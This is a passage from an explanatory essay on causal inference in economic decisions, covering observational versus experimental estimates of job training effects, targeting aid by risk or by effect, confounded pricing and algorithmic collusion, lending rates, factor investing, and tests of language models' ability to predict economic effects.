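Chetty and colleagues firmly rejected the hypothesis that their observational estimates were unbiased in all 37 trials, and estimated the typical bias at $1,717. Adding sampling error brought the typical total error to $2,073, slightly below the $2,126 for the trials themselves. But this assumes that an observational study would have more participants than a trial. With the same participants, the total observational error was $2,257. The comparison also depends on the trials being fairly small, since a larger sample reduces sampling error but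 not bias. Chetty leads an organisation that uses these methods to invest in training schemes.

To find out why they had done so much better than LaLonde, the researchers applied versions of LaLonde's approach to the same 37 trials. The table gives the typical bias. The small samples are about the size of the 1976 CPS, and the large ones are a tenth of the eligible population.

| Method and comparison sample | LaLonde's characteristics | Full set of characteristics |
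|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, small sample | $4,485 | $3,365 |
| Linear regression, large sample | $3,746 | $2,698 |
| Double machine learning, large sample | $3,279 | $1,717 |

Most of the gain from changing the comparison sample came from choosing people of similar ages who lived in the same places, rather than from the sample's size. Work history was the most important characteristic. A model that used only work history had a typical bias of $3,822, compared with $10,603 for one that used only demographic characteristics. The choice of estimator mattered less than one might expect. Using predicted earnings alone, without the propensity score, raised the bias only to $1,900.

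The full model still had an unrecorded confounder. Many adults enrol because they have just lost a job, which earlier years' records can't show. The model therefore missed much of Ashenfelter's dip and overpredicted earnings in the year of enrolment. But the effects of those job losses faded quickly, and the predictions for later years were close to the earnings of the trials' control groups. The Facebook experiments left little time for a confounder's effect to fade, because a sudden wish to buy a sofa affects purchases straight away and the median experiment lasted only 30 days.

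Results from other settings are less encouraging. Bernard, Bryan and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Should We Trust Observational Estimates?*, used 44 randomised trials of development programmes to measure the bias in observational estimates. They concluded that even an infinitely large observational study could reliably detect only effects of more than 0.3 standard deviations. If annual incomes had a standard deviation of $2,000, a programme would have to raise them by more than $600. Chetty and colleagues attribute the difference between these results and their own partly to the small datasets behind the estimates. When they trained their model on a similarly small sample, its typical bias was $3,407, about twice the $1,649 they got with the whole population.

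Young and Dillon (2026), in *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release*, studied a software feature that a company tested experimentally on one group of users and made optional for a similar group. They found that they could recover the feature's effect from data on users who opted in, but only with careful modelling choices. An analyst without an experiment has to get those choices right without knowing the true effect.

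Observational estimates are also more useful when the effect is large. Chetty and colleagues put the margin of error on a typical estimate at about $4,000 either way. Year Up United's effect is large enough that this margin leaves no real doubt that the programme raises earnings. For a Los Angeles scheme that gave welfare recipients subsidised jobs, they estimated a gain of $1,913, close to the trial's result of $2,004. But without the trial, researchers could not have used that estimate to rule out zero effect.

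## Should help go to those most at risk or to those it helps most?

An estimate of a training scheme's average effect can help a government decide whether to run the scheme, but not which applicants should get the places. Risk-based targeting gives the treatment to the people with the worst predicted outcomes, while effect-based targeting gives it to the people whose outcomes it is likely to improve most. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2024) describes risk-based targeting as widespread, with examples from humanitarian aid, homelessness services and schools. Risk-based targeting is easier because an organisation can often predict outcomes from records it already has, whereas finding out who benefits usually takes an experiment.

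### Two rankings of the same customers

Suppose a phone company has four groups of 1,000 customers and can offer some of them a discount to stay.

| Customers | Leave without the offer | Leave with the offer | Customers kept per 1,000 offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have already chosen another company | 60% | 58% | 20 |
| Are comparing prices | 30% | 15% | 150 |
| Rarely think about their contract | 20% | 28% | −80 |
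| Are content | 5% | 4% | 10 |

If Y is 1 for a customer who leaves, the first column of percentages is the risk, E[Y(0) | X = x]. The benefit of the offer is E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X = x], the difference between the two columns. With 1,000 offers, the company keeps 20 customers if it starts with the riskiest group and 150 if it starts with the most responsive. With 2,000 offers, it chooses the same two groups under either ranking and keeps 170 customers. With 3,000 offers, a company using the risk ranking also contacts the people who rarely think about their contract. The offer reminds some of them that they could leave, so the company keeps only 90 customers, compared with 180 under the effect ranking.

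The two rankings would agree if the offer persuaded the same fraction, say a fifth, of would-be leavers in every group to stay, because it would then reduce the riskiest customers' chance of leaving by the largest amount. Records of customers who never got an offer can't show whether this is true.

Retention campaigns can make customers more likely to leave. In a field experiment that Eva Ascarza and colleagues published in 2016, a phone company recommended cheaper plans to some of its customers. Of those who got a recommendation, 10 percent left, compared with 6 percent of those who didn't. One explanation is that the recommendation led customers to reconsider a contract they would otherwise have kept out of habit. *Retention Futility* (Ascarza, 2018) compared choosing customers by their predicted chance of leaving with choosing them by the campaign's estimated effect on them. According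 to the summary in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2024), choosing by predicted chance of leaving worked considerably worse.

### Reminding students about financial aid

Athey and colleagues made a similar comparison with data on over 53,000 community college students in New York City. US students have to renew their applications for federal financial aid every year. In 2017 and 2018, the City University of New York and the behavioural design organisation ideas42 sent randomly chosen students extra texts and emails reminding them to renew. The reminders raised the share who applied by the June priority deadline from 37 to 43 percent in 2017, and from 38 to 50 percent in 2018.

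The researchers then asked what would have happened in 2017 if the university had reminded only half of the students. The random assignment let them estimate this under any rule for choosing that half, and they tested each rule on students whose data they hadn't used to build it.

| Half of students who get reminders | Share of the gain from reminding everyone |
|---|---|
| Lowest predicted chance of applying | Less than a third |
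| Chosen at random | Half |
| Largest effects according to a causal forest | 68% |
| Largest effects according to a simple model based on the predicted chance of applying | About 75% |

Reminding the students who seemed to need it most would have been worse than picking names at random. Many students with a low chance of applying were probably too far from doing so for a text message to change the outcome. Some had dropped out, and the reminders had smaller effects on students who were no longer enrolled.

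The best rule gave priority to students with a middling chance of applying and put those with a low chance last. It was based on the assumption that a reminder multiplies every student's odds of applying by the same factor, which makes the gain largest for students in the middle. If that factor is 1.5, a reminder raises a 5 percent chance to 7.3 percent, a 50 percent chance to 60 percent and a 90 percent chance to 93.1 percent.

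Starting with the students most likely to apply also worked well, and it beat the causal forest when reminders went to a large share of students. But before the experiment, it could have seemed just as sensible to start with the students least likely to apply. Sending reminders to everyone would have been easier than targeting them, and the university could have done so because reminders are cheap and the researchers found no evidence that they discouraged anyone from applying.

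### Accurate warnings about school dropout

Wisconsin's early warning system, which ran from 2012 to 2023, used more than 40 characteristics to predict whether pupils would finish high school on time. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated it with nearly a decade of data. The system predicted graduation well. About 97 percent of the pupils it classed as low-risk graduated on time, compared with 70 percent of the high-risk group and around 90 percent of pupils across the state.

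The researchers tested whether the warnings helped by using a regression discontinuity design at the threshold for the high-risk label. They estimated that the label raised pupils' chances of graduating on time by 5 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from −2 to 12 percent, so the label may have helped substantially or not at all.

According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state did not tell schools how to act on the scores and did not systematically record what help they gave. Researchers therefore can't tell whether schools helped the wrong pupils, gave help that didn't work, or did little with the scores. Perdomo and colleagues also describe a randomised trial of early warning systems in 73 schools in three other Midwestern states. After a year, chronic absence had fallen slightly in the schools that used one, but suspensions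 and low grades had not changed.

The Wisconsin researchers argue that the state could have done just as well by ranking schools and districts instead of pupils. Five schools accounted for a tenth of the state's dropouts, and within the same school environment, characteristics such as test scores were only weakly related to graduation. The argument depends on help working equally well for any pupil who isn't already very likely to graduate. If it does, more precise predictions of individual risk add little. If help works much better for some pupils than for others, ranking schools or ranking pupils by risk could miss those who would gain most.

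### Why a risk score can still win

Effects are harder to estimate than outcomes. Suppose about half of a group of similar jobseekers find work. An analyst can estimate that share from 200 untrained jobseekers with a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. If 100 of the 200 had been trained, the estimated effect of training would have a standard error of about 7.1 points, because the effect is the difference between two averages, each from half as many people. Reducing the standard error to 3.5 points would take 800 jobseekers. Effects also often vary less between people than outcomes do, which makes differences in effects even harder to detect.

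Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021), in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same*, argue that this changes what a good model is. Errors in estimated effects matter only when they change a decision, so the researchers recommend judging a model by its regret,

E[Y(a*(X)) − Y(â(X))]

where a*(X) is the best decision for someone with characteristics X, â(X) is the decision the model leads to, and higher values of Y are better.

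By this standard, a biased estimate can be better than an unbiased one. Suppose an offer is worth making if it raises the chance of a purchase by at least 1 percentage point, and its true effect on some group is 3 points. A small experiment might give an unbiased estimate with a standard error of 3. That estimate would fall below 1 about a quarter of the time, leading the company to withhold a worthwhile offer. Estimates from a large set of confounded records might centre on 2, which is too low, but with a standard error of 0.5 they would lead to the wrong decision only about 2 percent of the time. If a larger bias centred them on 0.5, they would lead to the wrong decision 84 percent of the time, and adding more records of the same kind would raise that percentage.

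Which of these cases applies depends on the direction of the bias as well as its size. Fernández-Loría and Provost point out that confounding can even help if it exaggerates the largest effects most, as might happen if ads work best on likely buyers. At eBay, confounding did the opposite because it made search ads seem to work on frequent customers.

Predicted outcomes can also work in place of estimated effects. Fernández-Loría and Provost show this with a randomised experiment on nearly 14 million users of the advertising platform Criteo, 85 percent of whom were in the group targeted with ads. They trained one decision tree to estimate the ads' effect on purchases and similar actions, and another to predict those actions without ads, using only the 15 percent who weren't targeted. When they tested both trees on other users, choosing people by the second tree's predictions produced at least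 as many extra actions for any given cost as choosing them by the first tree's estimates. The second tree's ranking put the people most likely to buy first, whereas a school or charity that uses risk-based targeting starts with the people expected to do worst. In New York too, starting with the students most likely to apply worked much better than starting with those least likely to.

The best rule for the New York reminders combined prediction with a causal estimate. Athey and colleagues predicted, fairly precisely, each student's chance of applying without a reminder, then estimated a single number for the reminder's effect on the odds of applying. The causal forest had to estimate how the effect varied with every characteristic, and it exaggerated the differences. In the 2017 data, when its estimates for students differed by 10 points, the actual effects differed by only about 6 to 8.

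The simple rule would fail if effects varied in ways unrelated to a student's chance of applying. The researchers therefore tried a hybrid rule that combined the predicted chance with the causal forest's estimates, using weights estimated from the data. On the real data, the hybrid did about as well as the simple rule, or slightly worse. In simulations, the simple rule was best when effects varied little, with the hybrid close behind, while the causal forest was best when effects varied a lot, and the hybrid matched it. Halving the number of students favoured the simple rule because it required less estimation.

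Sharma and Wilder compared risk-based and effect-based targeting in five randomised trials. The treatments were grants to very poor families in India, the job training that LaLonde studied, liquorice for sore throats after surgery, acupuncture for chronic headaches, and small classes in Tennessee schools. In most trials, people with worse predicted outcomes seemed to gain more, but the estimates were imprecise, and the job-training data showed no such tendency. Effect-based targeting clearly beat risk-based targeting only in the Tennessee trial. In the other four, the difference was within the margin of error.

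The researchers then simulated a much better model of effects by ranking people with scores that drew on their actual outcomes, which no real decision-maker would have in advance. Effect-based targeting then did better in all five trials. It usually still did better when they biased the data by removing treated people who seemed to have gained most and untreated people who seemed to have least to gain. But the scores also reflect luck. A trainee who happened to earn a lot that year would rank highly even if the training had done nothing, so the simulation probably overstates how much targeting would improve with better data.

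An organisation can choose a rule without settling this question in general. Fernández-Loría and Provost note that comparing finished models usually takes much less experimental data than training a model to estimate effects. A lender or employment office that can't run a large experiment could still run a small one to check whether the people it ranks as most at risk gain more from help than people chosen at random.

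### Who has the stronger claim?

A company choosing which customers to offer a discount can aim for the largest total profit. A government or charity may think that 100 dollars matters more to a very poor family than to a slightly better-off one, even if the second family would use it to raise its income by more. An experiment can measure how much each family gains, but it can't determine how much weight each gain should get.

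*Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2025) studied cash transfers in rural Kenya. The charity GiveDirectly, which Niehaus co-founded, gave eligible households in randomly chosen villages about $1,000 each, equal to three quarters of an average household's annual spending. The researchers had data on 4,749 eligible households in villages with and without transfers. They used 16 characteristics, such as household size and livestock ownership, to separately predict how poor each household would be without a transfer and how much it would gain from one.

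Haushofer and colleagues' 2022 working paper compares the half of households predicted to be poorest with the half predicted to gain most. Consumption per person was 45 percent lower in the poorest half, but the transfer raised household consumption by 64 percent more in the half predicted to gain most. Household size was the best predictor of both poverty and gains. Larger households were better off per person and gained more, perhaps because they could spare someone to try a riskier but more profitable activity.

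The choice of statistical method affected how large the trade-off seemed. The researchers used ordinary regression to predict consumption with and without a transfer, and took the difference as the household's gain. The households this method selected appeared to gain more than twice as much as they actually did. If noise makes the prediction without a transfer 100 dollars too low, the household looks 100 dollars poorer and also seems to gain 100 dollars more. Such errors make the poorest households also look like the ones that gain most.

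To combine poverty and gains in one ranking, the researchers valued each person's consumption y as

W(y) = (1 − e^(−αy)) / α

and ranked households by how much a transfer would raise the total of W across their members. When α is zero, a dollar counts equally for everyone. As α increases, a dollar counts for more if it goes to a poorer person. The table compares the value of an extra dollar for someone who consumes $500 a year and someone who consumes $900, which are close to the averages in the two groups. The last two columns show what share of the best half of households to treat came from each group. The groups overlap, so these shares can add up to more than 100 percent.

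| α | Value of a dollar at $500 compared with $900 | Share from the poorest half | Share from the half that gains most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 26% | 100% |
| 0.0005 | 1.2 | 43% | 79% |
| 0.001 | 1.5 | 54% | 68% |
| 0.0075 | 20 | 91% | 35% |
| 0.015 | 403 | 96% | 29% |

With a moderate preference for the poor, the best list includes many households from both groups. It closely matches the list of the poorest only when a dollar is worth many times more to the poorer person. Haushofer and colleagues conclude that targeting by poverty alone makes sense only for someone with "extremely redistributive" preferences. Logarithmic utility, a common assumption in economics, would make the dollar worth 1.8 times as much to the poorer person. Choosing a factor of 20 instead would not be a statistical mistake. Every household in the study was poor enough to live under a thatched roof, so these results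 don't show what would happen if the charity had to choose between them and much richer families.

Sharma and Wilder asked a similar question about their five trials. Where effect-based targeting worked at all, risk-based targeting usually became the better choice only if a policymaker gave a person at the 75th percentile of risk at least 4.5 times the weight of someone at the 25th. Like the Kenyan calculation, this assumes the aim is to improve people's outcomes. Some people believe the worst-off have a claim to help because of their need, regardless of how much they would gain. Sharma and Wilder acknowledge that targeting a direct measure of vulnerability may suit that view better.

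If the aim is to make the worst-off better off, giving them more weight can't justify a treatment that does nothing for them. A small effect may be a reason to change the treatment. In Kenya, households headed by widows and those with few working-age adults tended to gain less from the cash. Haushofer and colleagues warn that giving transfers only to the households that gain most could deepen inequalities, and suggest that the others might need longer support or a different kind of help. The New York students who were least likely to apply for aid gained little from text messages, but the trial didn't test whether an appointment with an adviser would have helped them more.

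## What goes wrong when prices, loans and investments rest on correlations?

Many firms can't run an experiment before every decision, so they fit a model to past transactions and choose the price, loan terms or investments that it predicts will do best. The hypothetical hotel that charged 200 every night lost money this way. How much a real firm loses depends on what produced the correlation and how the firm uses it.

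### Prices chosen from past sales

A seller with a unit cost of c wants the price p that maximises (p − c) × E[Y | do(price = p)], where Y is the number of units sold. *The Power and Limits of Predictive Approaches to Observational-Data-Driven Optimization* (Bertsimas and Kallus, 2016) studies the effect of instead using E[Y | price = p], the average number sold when the price was p in the past.

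In one example, a university shop buys hooded sweatshirts for $19 and has sold them at either $20 or $28. It sold an average of 10/9 a day at $20 and 1/9 a day at $28. One consultant, Alice, treats these averages as the effects of the price. She calculates a daily profit of $1.11 at $20 and $1.00 at $28, so she recommends $20. Another consultant, Bob, uses a different model that fits the same records exactly but implies daily profits of $1.07 at $20 and $1.36 at $28, so he recommends $28. Alice is right if the shop chose its prices without regard to demand. But if it tended to cut the price on days with a big home game, when more people wanted a sweatshirt anyway, Bob is right. The sales records alone can't show how the shop chose its prices.

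A seller who sets prices from correlations can lose all its profit. Bertsimas and Kallus simulated a seller with no costs whose past prices depended on a market condition that the analyst leaves out. The analyst predicts average sales of 22.1 − 0.39p² at price p, but if the seller imposes that price, average sales are actually 18.75 − p². Based on these predictions, the analyst would choose a price of 4.33 and expect a profit of about 64. The seller would sell nothing at that price, while a price of 2.50 would earn 31.25.

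That simulation has severe confounding. When confounding is mild, a seller can use the wrong demand curve and still pick a good price. Suppose true demand is a straight line, and the error due to confounding is never more than a share γ of the sales the seller would make at the lowest possible price. Bertsimas and Kallus prove that the seller then earns at least

1 − 4γ − 4γ^(3/2) − γ²

of the best possible profit. This guarantees about 96 percent of the profit if γ is 1 percent and 75 percent if γ is 5 percent, but nothing once γ passes 17 percent. A seller usually can't measure γ. The direction of the confounding also matters. Shops often advertise a product and discount it at the same time, so demand is strongest when the price is low. The researchers prove a more generous guarantee for this case, under some further assumptions. It doesn't cover hotels, which tend to charge more when demand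 is strong.

The researchers also tested the predictive approach on an online car lender's real records, treating the interest rate as the price. Applicants had either accepted or declined the rate they were quoted. The lender had set rates using credit information and other criteria, which probably also affected whether people accepted. For example, people with poor credit may get high rates and accept them because they have few other offers, which would make applicants in general look more willing to accept high rates than they are.

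Bertsimas and Kallus split the applicants into 16 groups by credit score, loan length and period. Rates set using a flexible predictive model were significantly less profitable than the best available in 13 of the groups. With logistic regression, a simpler model, this happened in 9. A model that adjusted for confounding recovered 70 percent of the profit lost with the flexible model and 36 percent of that lost with logistic regression. These figures depend on the assumption that the recorded characteristics, such as credit score and loan amount, capture all the confounding. Bertsimas and Kallus think they do, but had no experiment to check this against.

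### Algorithms that ignore their rivals

A rival's price can bias a demand model too, if it tends to move with the seller's own. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, simulated two sellers with the same demand curve. With prices in cents and sales rescaled to give round numbers, each of them sells

48 − 0.9p + 0.6r

units, where p is its own price and r is its rival's. If both know this formula and each chooses its best response to the other, they will charge 40 cents, the competitive price. If they colluded to maximise their joint profit, they would charge 80.

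Now suppose each seller uses an algorithm that records only its own prices and sales. A seller that raises its price by 10 cents while its rival's stays the same loses 9 sales. If the rival happens to raise its price by 10 cents at the same time, the seller regains 6 of them and loses only 3. The algorithm attributes the whole change to its own price, so it concludes that customers hardly care about price. In general, the slope it learns is

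−0.9 + 0.6 × Cov(p, r) / Var(p)

Let κ stand for Cov(p, r) / Var(p), and suppose it stays fixed. If both sellers keep choosing the price that looks most profitable, their prices will settle at 48 / (1.8 − 0.6(1 + κ)).

| κ, how far the rival's price has moved with the seller's | Sales the seller seems to lose per extra cent | Price where both settle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 40 cents |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 53 cents |
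| 1 | 0.3 | 80 cents |

At 80 cents, each seller makes 24 sales and earns 1,920 cents. Either could earn 2,560 cents by cutting its price to 53 while the other stayed at 80. Neither algorithm learns this, because its records contain no case in which it cut its price alone. The sellers end up charging the collusive price without communicating, making threats or observing each other.

*Learning and Pricing with Models That Do Not Explicitly Incorporate Competition* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2015) studies independent sellers that repeatedly fit a demand curve to their own records and then charge the price that looks best. According to the summary by Hansen and colleagues, the sellers reach the competitive price if they already know how their own price affects their sales and estimate only the overall level of demand. If they know the level but have to estimate the effect of price,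 they reach the collusive price. If they have to estimate both, the result depends on their starting prices.

Hansen and colleagues studied algorithms that experiment by scoring every possible price and charging the one with the highest score. Each score is the price's average profit so far plus a bonus that is larger for prices the algorithm has rarely tried. Suppose there are only two prices and sales contain no random variation. After trying each price once, two identical algorithms have identical scores, so they always charge the same price from the third round onwards. Each then compares the profit when both charge the high price with the profit when both charge the low one, and the high price earns more.

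Random variation in sales disrupts this pattern by giving the two algorithms different records. In simulations with 91 possible prices and 2 million rounds, the sellers typically ended up charging 47 cents when sales were very noisy and 75 cents when they were not. A cruder algorithm that picked a price at random 1 percent of the time stayed close to the competitive price no matter how noisy sales were, because its experiments didn't depend on its rival's.

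*Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) shows, however, that starting with independent experiments isn't enough. Suppose both sellers first try random prices averaging 30 cents. Their prices are unrelated, so both learn the true slope, and each calculates a best price of (48 + 0.6 × 30) / 1.8, or about 37 cents. Both raise their prices at once, which makes the prices in their records correlated. Each then underestimates how much customers care about price and raises its price further. The paper proves that prices end up above the competitive level whenever the sellers' starting prices are similar enough and either both above or both below that level.

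In two other 2026 papers that Baek and colleagues discuss, prices did reach the competitive level when sellers kept changing them randomly and independently. Such changes might be a remedy, but sellers have little reason to make them if the correlated prices earn them more.

Evidence from real markets is weaker. Hansen and colleagues compared the prices charged by the two most prominent sellers of each of 830 best-selling products on Amazon. For many products, the two sellers' prices were either almost unrelated or almost perfectly correlated. Products with steadier demand, judged by how regularly new reviews appeared, had more closely correlated prices and higher prices relative to other sellers. This fits the theory, but the researchers didn't know which algorithms the sellers used or what their costs were. A shared supplier could also make two sellers' prices move together.

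Baek and colleagues simulated the Boston rental market, treating 801 representative homes as separate competitors. They assumed that actual rents were competitive and calculated that a monopolist would charge about 25 percent more. When simulated landlords used the algorithm, rents rose above the actual level for most starting prices, often within a few rounds. The researchers say many firms use simple methods like this one, but their simulation can't show whether Boston landlords use them.

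Firms that buy similar software can also end up with correlated prices. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025) models two firms that use algorithms to predict what each customer will pay. In this setting, customers are always worse off when the two algorithms make more similar errors, which could happen if the firms train them on similar data or build them on the same model.

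### What a new interest rate would change

In the car-loan study, the profit on a loan was its interest rate minus 2 percent, which leaves out any effect of the rate on whether borrowers repay. A lender makes a similar assumption if it uses an ordinary default score to choose new terms, because the score is based on how people repaid under the terms they had. For example, if the lender gave high credit limits to customers it trusted, their low default rate doesn't show that it would be safe to raise everyone else's limit.

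A higher rate can increase defaults in two ways. It may put off careful borrowers, so the people who accept are riskier, which economists call adverse selection. It may also create what they call moral hazard, making the same people less likely to repay because they owe more or have less to gain by staying in good standing. Suppose a lender advertises one monthly rate but sometimes surprises people with a lower one after they have applied.

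| Rate advertised | Rate charged | Defaults per 100 borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 12% | 20 |
| 12% | 8% | 17 |
| 8% | 8% | 15 |

The first two rows describe people who accepted the same offer, so the rate caused the 3 extra defaults at 12 percent. Borrowers in the last two rows pay the same rate but responded to different offers, so the difference of 2 comes from who applied. Cutting the rate for existing customers would prevent 3 defaults per 100, while advertising the lower rate to new customers would mean 5 fewer per 100. A lender that always charges the rate it advertises has no data for the middle row, so it can't separate the two effects.

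Karlan and Zinman (2009), in *Observing Unobservables*, reproduced the situation in that middle row in a real market. They worked with a large South African lender that typically charged about 200 percent a year on small loans, most of them for four months. In 2003 the lender wrote to 57,533 former customers with good repayment records and offered each a randomly chosen rate between 3.25 percent a month and the customer's normal rate, which was at most 11.75 percent a month. 5,028 customers applied, and the lender approved 4,348 of them.

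The lender revealed the actual rate only after approving a loan. This rate was also random, and in 41 percent of cases it was lower than the advertised one. The lender also promised a randomly chosen 47 percent of borrowers the same low rate on future loans for a year if they kept up their repayments, which gave people with identical loans different reasons to repay. The surprises seem to have worked as intended, since neither the decision to apply nor the loan officer's decision was related to the hidden rates, and only about 3 percent of those who got a lower rate changed the size of their loan.

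Karlan and Zinman found strong evidence of moral hazard and weaker evidence of selection. They roughly estimated that moral hazard accounted for perhaps 13 to 21 percent of defaults. The lender's repeat customers normally defaulted on about 15 percent of loans, so this would be 2 or 3 defaults per 100 loans. Their definition of moral hazard includes borrowers' responses to both the current rate and the promise of cheap future loans, so the estimate doesn't show what a rate cut alone would achieve.

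The results may also differ for new customers. The lender already knew how these people had repaid, so a high rate was less likely to attract borrowers whose risk it couldn't see. It also wrote to 3,000 strangers, but only one borrowed. And because the experiment only lowered rates, it can't show what would happen if a lender raised them above their usual level.

A lender can choose a rate for similar new customers by randomising only the advertised rate, because the experiment measures the rate's combined effect on how many people accept, who they are and how well they repay. Separating selection from moral hazard matters when the lender wants to change existing loans or choose between better screening and stronger incentives to repay.

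### Factors that predict returns

Factor investing means buying shares with some characteristic, such as a low price relative to the company's assets, that has been correlated with high returns in the past. Investors manage trillions of dollars this way, according to *A Protocol for Causal Factor Investing*, but many of the strategies have disappointed. CXO Advisory's *Failure of Non-causal Factor Strategies* reports that, from May 2007 onward, an index combining several factors had an excess return of only 0.82 percent before costs and a Sharpe ratio (return relative to risk) of 0.22.

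The usual explanation for why investment factors fail is data mining. If researchers test 200 useless factors at the 5 percent significance level, about 10 will appear to work. *The Case for Causal Factor Investing* (López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, 2024) argues that researchers also choose which variables to include by how well the model explains returns, without asking what causes what. They may therefore leave out confounders or include colliders.

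Suppose a share's return r depends on a factor x and on the company's debt z:

r = βx + δz + u

where u is noise. A researcher who leaves out debt will estimate a premium of β + δκ on the factor, where κ = Cov(x, z) / Var(x) is now how much debt rises with the factor. Let β be 0.5 percent and δ be 1 percent, and suppose high-factor companies have had slightly less debt, with κ = −0.2. The estimate is then 0.3. An investor who buys shares with x = 1 and bets against shares with x = −1 expects to earn 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 percent.

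If high-factor companies later pay off much more of their debt, so that κ falls to −0.8, the same portfolio will lose 0.6 percent, even though β and δ have not changed and the researcher had the right sign for β. An investor who had kept debt equal on both sides of the portfolio would have earned 1 percent in both periods. *Why Has Factor Investing Failed?* (López de Prado and Zoonekynd, 2024) proves that specification errors can cause losses under these conditions, and argues that they explain the erratic record of factor strategies better than changing premiums do.

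Including a collider can do more damage. Suppose debt doesn't matter, so that r = 0.5x + u, and trading volume is v = r + x + w, where w is noise with the same variance as u. Investors trade a share more when its return is high and when it scores highly on the factor, so volume is a collider. Someone who knows x and v can work out that u + w = v − 1.5x, and the best guess of u is half of that. A regression on both variables therefore gives

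predicted return = 0.5x + 0.5(v − 1.5x) = −0.25x + 0.5v

The factor now appears to reduce returns. An investor who believes this will buy shares with x = −1 and bet against those with x = 1. The investor will expect to gain 0.5 percent but will lose 1 percent. Yet adding volume halves the unexplained variation in returns, so a researcher who chooses models by their fit will prefer the wrong model.

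### Does an investor need to know the cause?

An investor who buys a few shares doesn't change the company's characteristics or its return, so by the sealed-envelope test the decision needs only a good forecast. In the debt example, the estimate of 0.3 gave correct forecasts while κ stayed at −0.2, even though it was wrong about what the factor does. The problem arose when the pattern changed. A causal model might have warned the investor of that change, but so might tracking changes in the companies' debts. Causal variables also don't always give better forecasts in new settings, as Nastl and Hardt found in tests on social and health data.

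The collider example also depends on a mistake that careful forecasters avoid, which is using next month's trading volume when nobody knows it at the time of choosing shares. A backtest, which simulates a strategy on past data, would show the loss if it used only the information available at the time of each trade. The error is more dangerous when a researcher estimates a premium to explain returns and then gives the estimate to someone else to trade on.

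Supporters of the causal critique accept that data mining partly explains factor investing's disappointing results. López de Prado (2022), in *Causal Factor Investing*, blames both overfitted backtests and badly specified models. According to an article from the CFA Institute (2025), a professional body for investment managers, the data-mining explanation is "correct but incomplete", and most factor models still come from methods that confuse association with causation. López de Prado and Zoonekynd (2025) make the same case in *Causality and Factor Investing*, a primer for investors. But these arguments don't establish how much of the disappointing performance comes from specification errors. LeCompte, in *Inherent Misspecification of Factor Models?*, points out that the 2024 paper on why factor investing failed contains logical derivations and no empirical test.

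Crowding is another possible cause. Suppose a share costs 100 today and will be worth 105 in a year, a return of 5 percent. If enough investors learn that such shares do well and bid the price up to 103, anyone who buys at that price will earn only 1.9 percent. Existing owners gain 3 percent from the rise, which improves the factor's recent record while its future returns fall.

The timing of a decline in a factor's returns offers some evidence about its cause. A factor that researchers found by luck should stop working as soon as they apply it to new data, while crowding should reduce returns as more money follows the strategy. If an omitted variable caused the decline, returns should change when that variable's relation to the factor changes, whether or not anyone else is using the strategy. These causes can overlap, and returns are so noisy that it may take decades to tell them apart.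 Crowding also limits the argument that investors need only forecasts, because a fund large enough to move prices changes the return it is trying to predict and so needs to estimate the effect of its own trades.

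## Can language models supply causal answers about the economy?

A hotel owner who has no analyst and can't run a pricing experiment can still ask a chatbot how a higher price would affect bookings. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, which are neural networks trained to predict the next word in huge amounts of text. The owner could also have the chatbot play several hundred guests and count how many book, or give it the hotel's records and have it carry out a study. These three uses go wrong for different reasons, and researchers have mostly tested them separately.

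### Causal parrots

Matej Zečević and colleagues argued in 2023 that language models are "causal parrots". A model trained to predict text learns which words go together, which is a predictive association like any other. If thousands of authors have written that smoking causes cancer, the model can repeat the claim without being able to work it out. On this view, more text would not help, just as the owner of the invented hotel could not learn the effect of a price from more nights of booking records.

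Text, unlike booking records, includes the results of interventions. A model trained on reports of the Pennsylvania bonus experiment, for example, can produce the statement that one of the schemes got jobseekers back to work sooner. That statement is causal because it rests on random assignment, and it remains causal when repeated. Similarly, most people know that smoking causes cancer only because they read or heard it.

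The reply seems right about effects that researchers have already measured well. But the same text also contains correlations, such as the observation that expensive hotels are full, and few decisions concern exactly the people and places in a published study. A useful model would have to recognise which reports rest on good evidence and whether they apply to the case at hand.

### When a finding doesn't travel

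In *EconCausal*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can judge how effects differ between settings. They collected 10,490 findings from 2,595 studies in leading economics and finance journals. Each finding consists of a cause, an outcome, a description of the setting and the direction of the effect (positive, negative, mixed, or not statistically significant). In the simplest task, a model reads the setting and predicts the direction. The best models were right about 84 percent of the time.

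In a harder task, the model first receives the result of a related study. For example, it is given the finding that a higher subsidy increased the take-up of insurance in a field experiment in Jiangxi, China, and must predict what a study of a subsidised American insurance exchange found. Across 415 such pairs, 19 models averaged 74.75 percent accuracy. This is only slightly better than copying the first study's answer, which would have scored 70.12 percent because the two studies agreed in 291 of the pairs. In the 124 pairs where they disagreed, the models averaged 44.27 percent.

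The researchers also asked about the same studies with no example, and with one from an unrelated study. The table gives the average accuracy.

| What the model saw first | Studies agree | Studies disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.3% | 55.8% |
| An unrelated study's result | 79.4% | 51.8% |
| A related study's result | 87.7% | 44.3% |

Giving a language model a related result improved its answers when the result pointed toward the correct answer, but otherwise made them worse. Many business tools search for relevant documents and give them to a language model before it answers. If the search finds one good study from a different setting, the answer may be worse than if the search had found nothing.

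The models did worst on findings of no significant effect, which they predicted correctly only 19.16 percent of the time. If a government asked about 100 programmes for which studies had found no significant effect, the models would predict an effect, or a mixed one, for about 80 of them. Some of those predictions may be closer to the truth than the studies, because a small study can miss a real effect. Even so, models that so rarely predict no effect are little help in deciding which programmes to drop.

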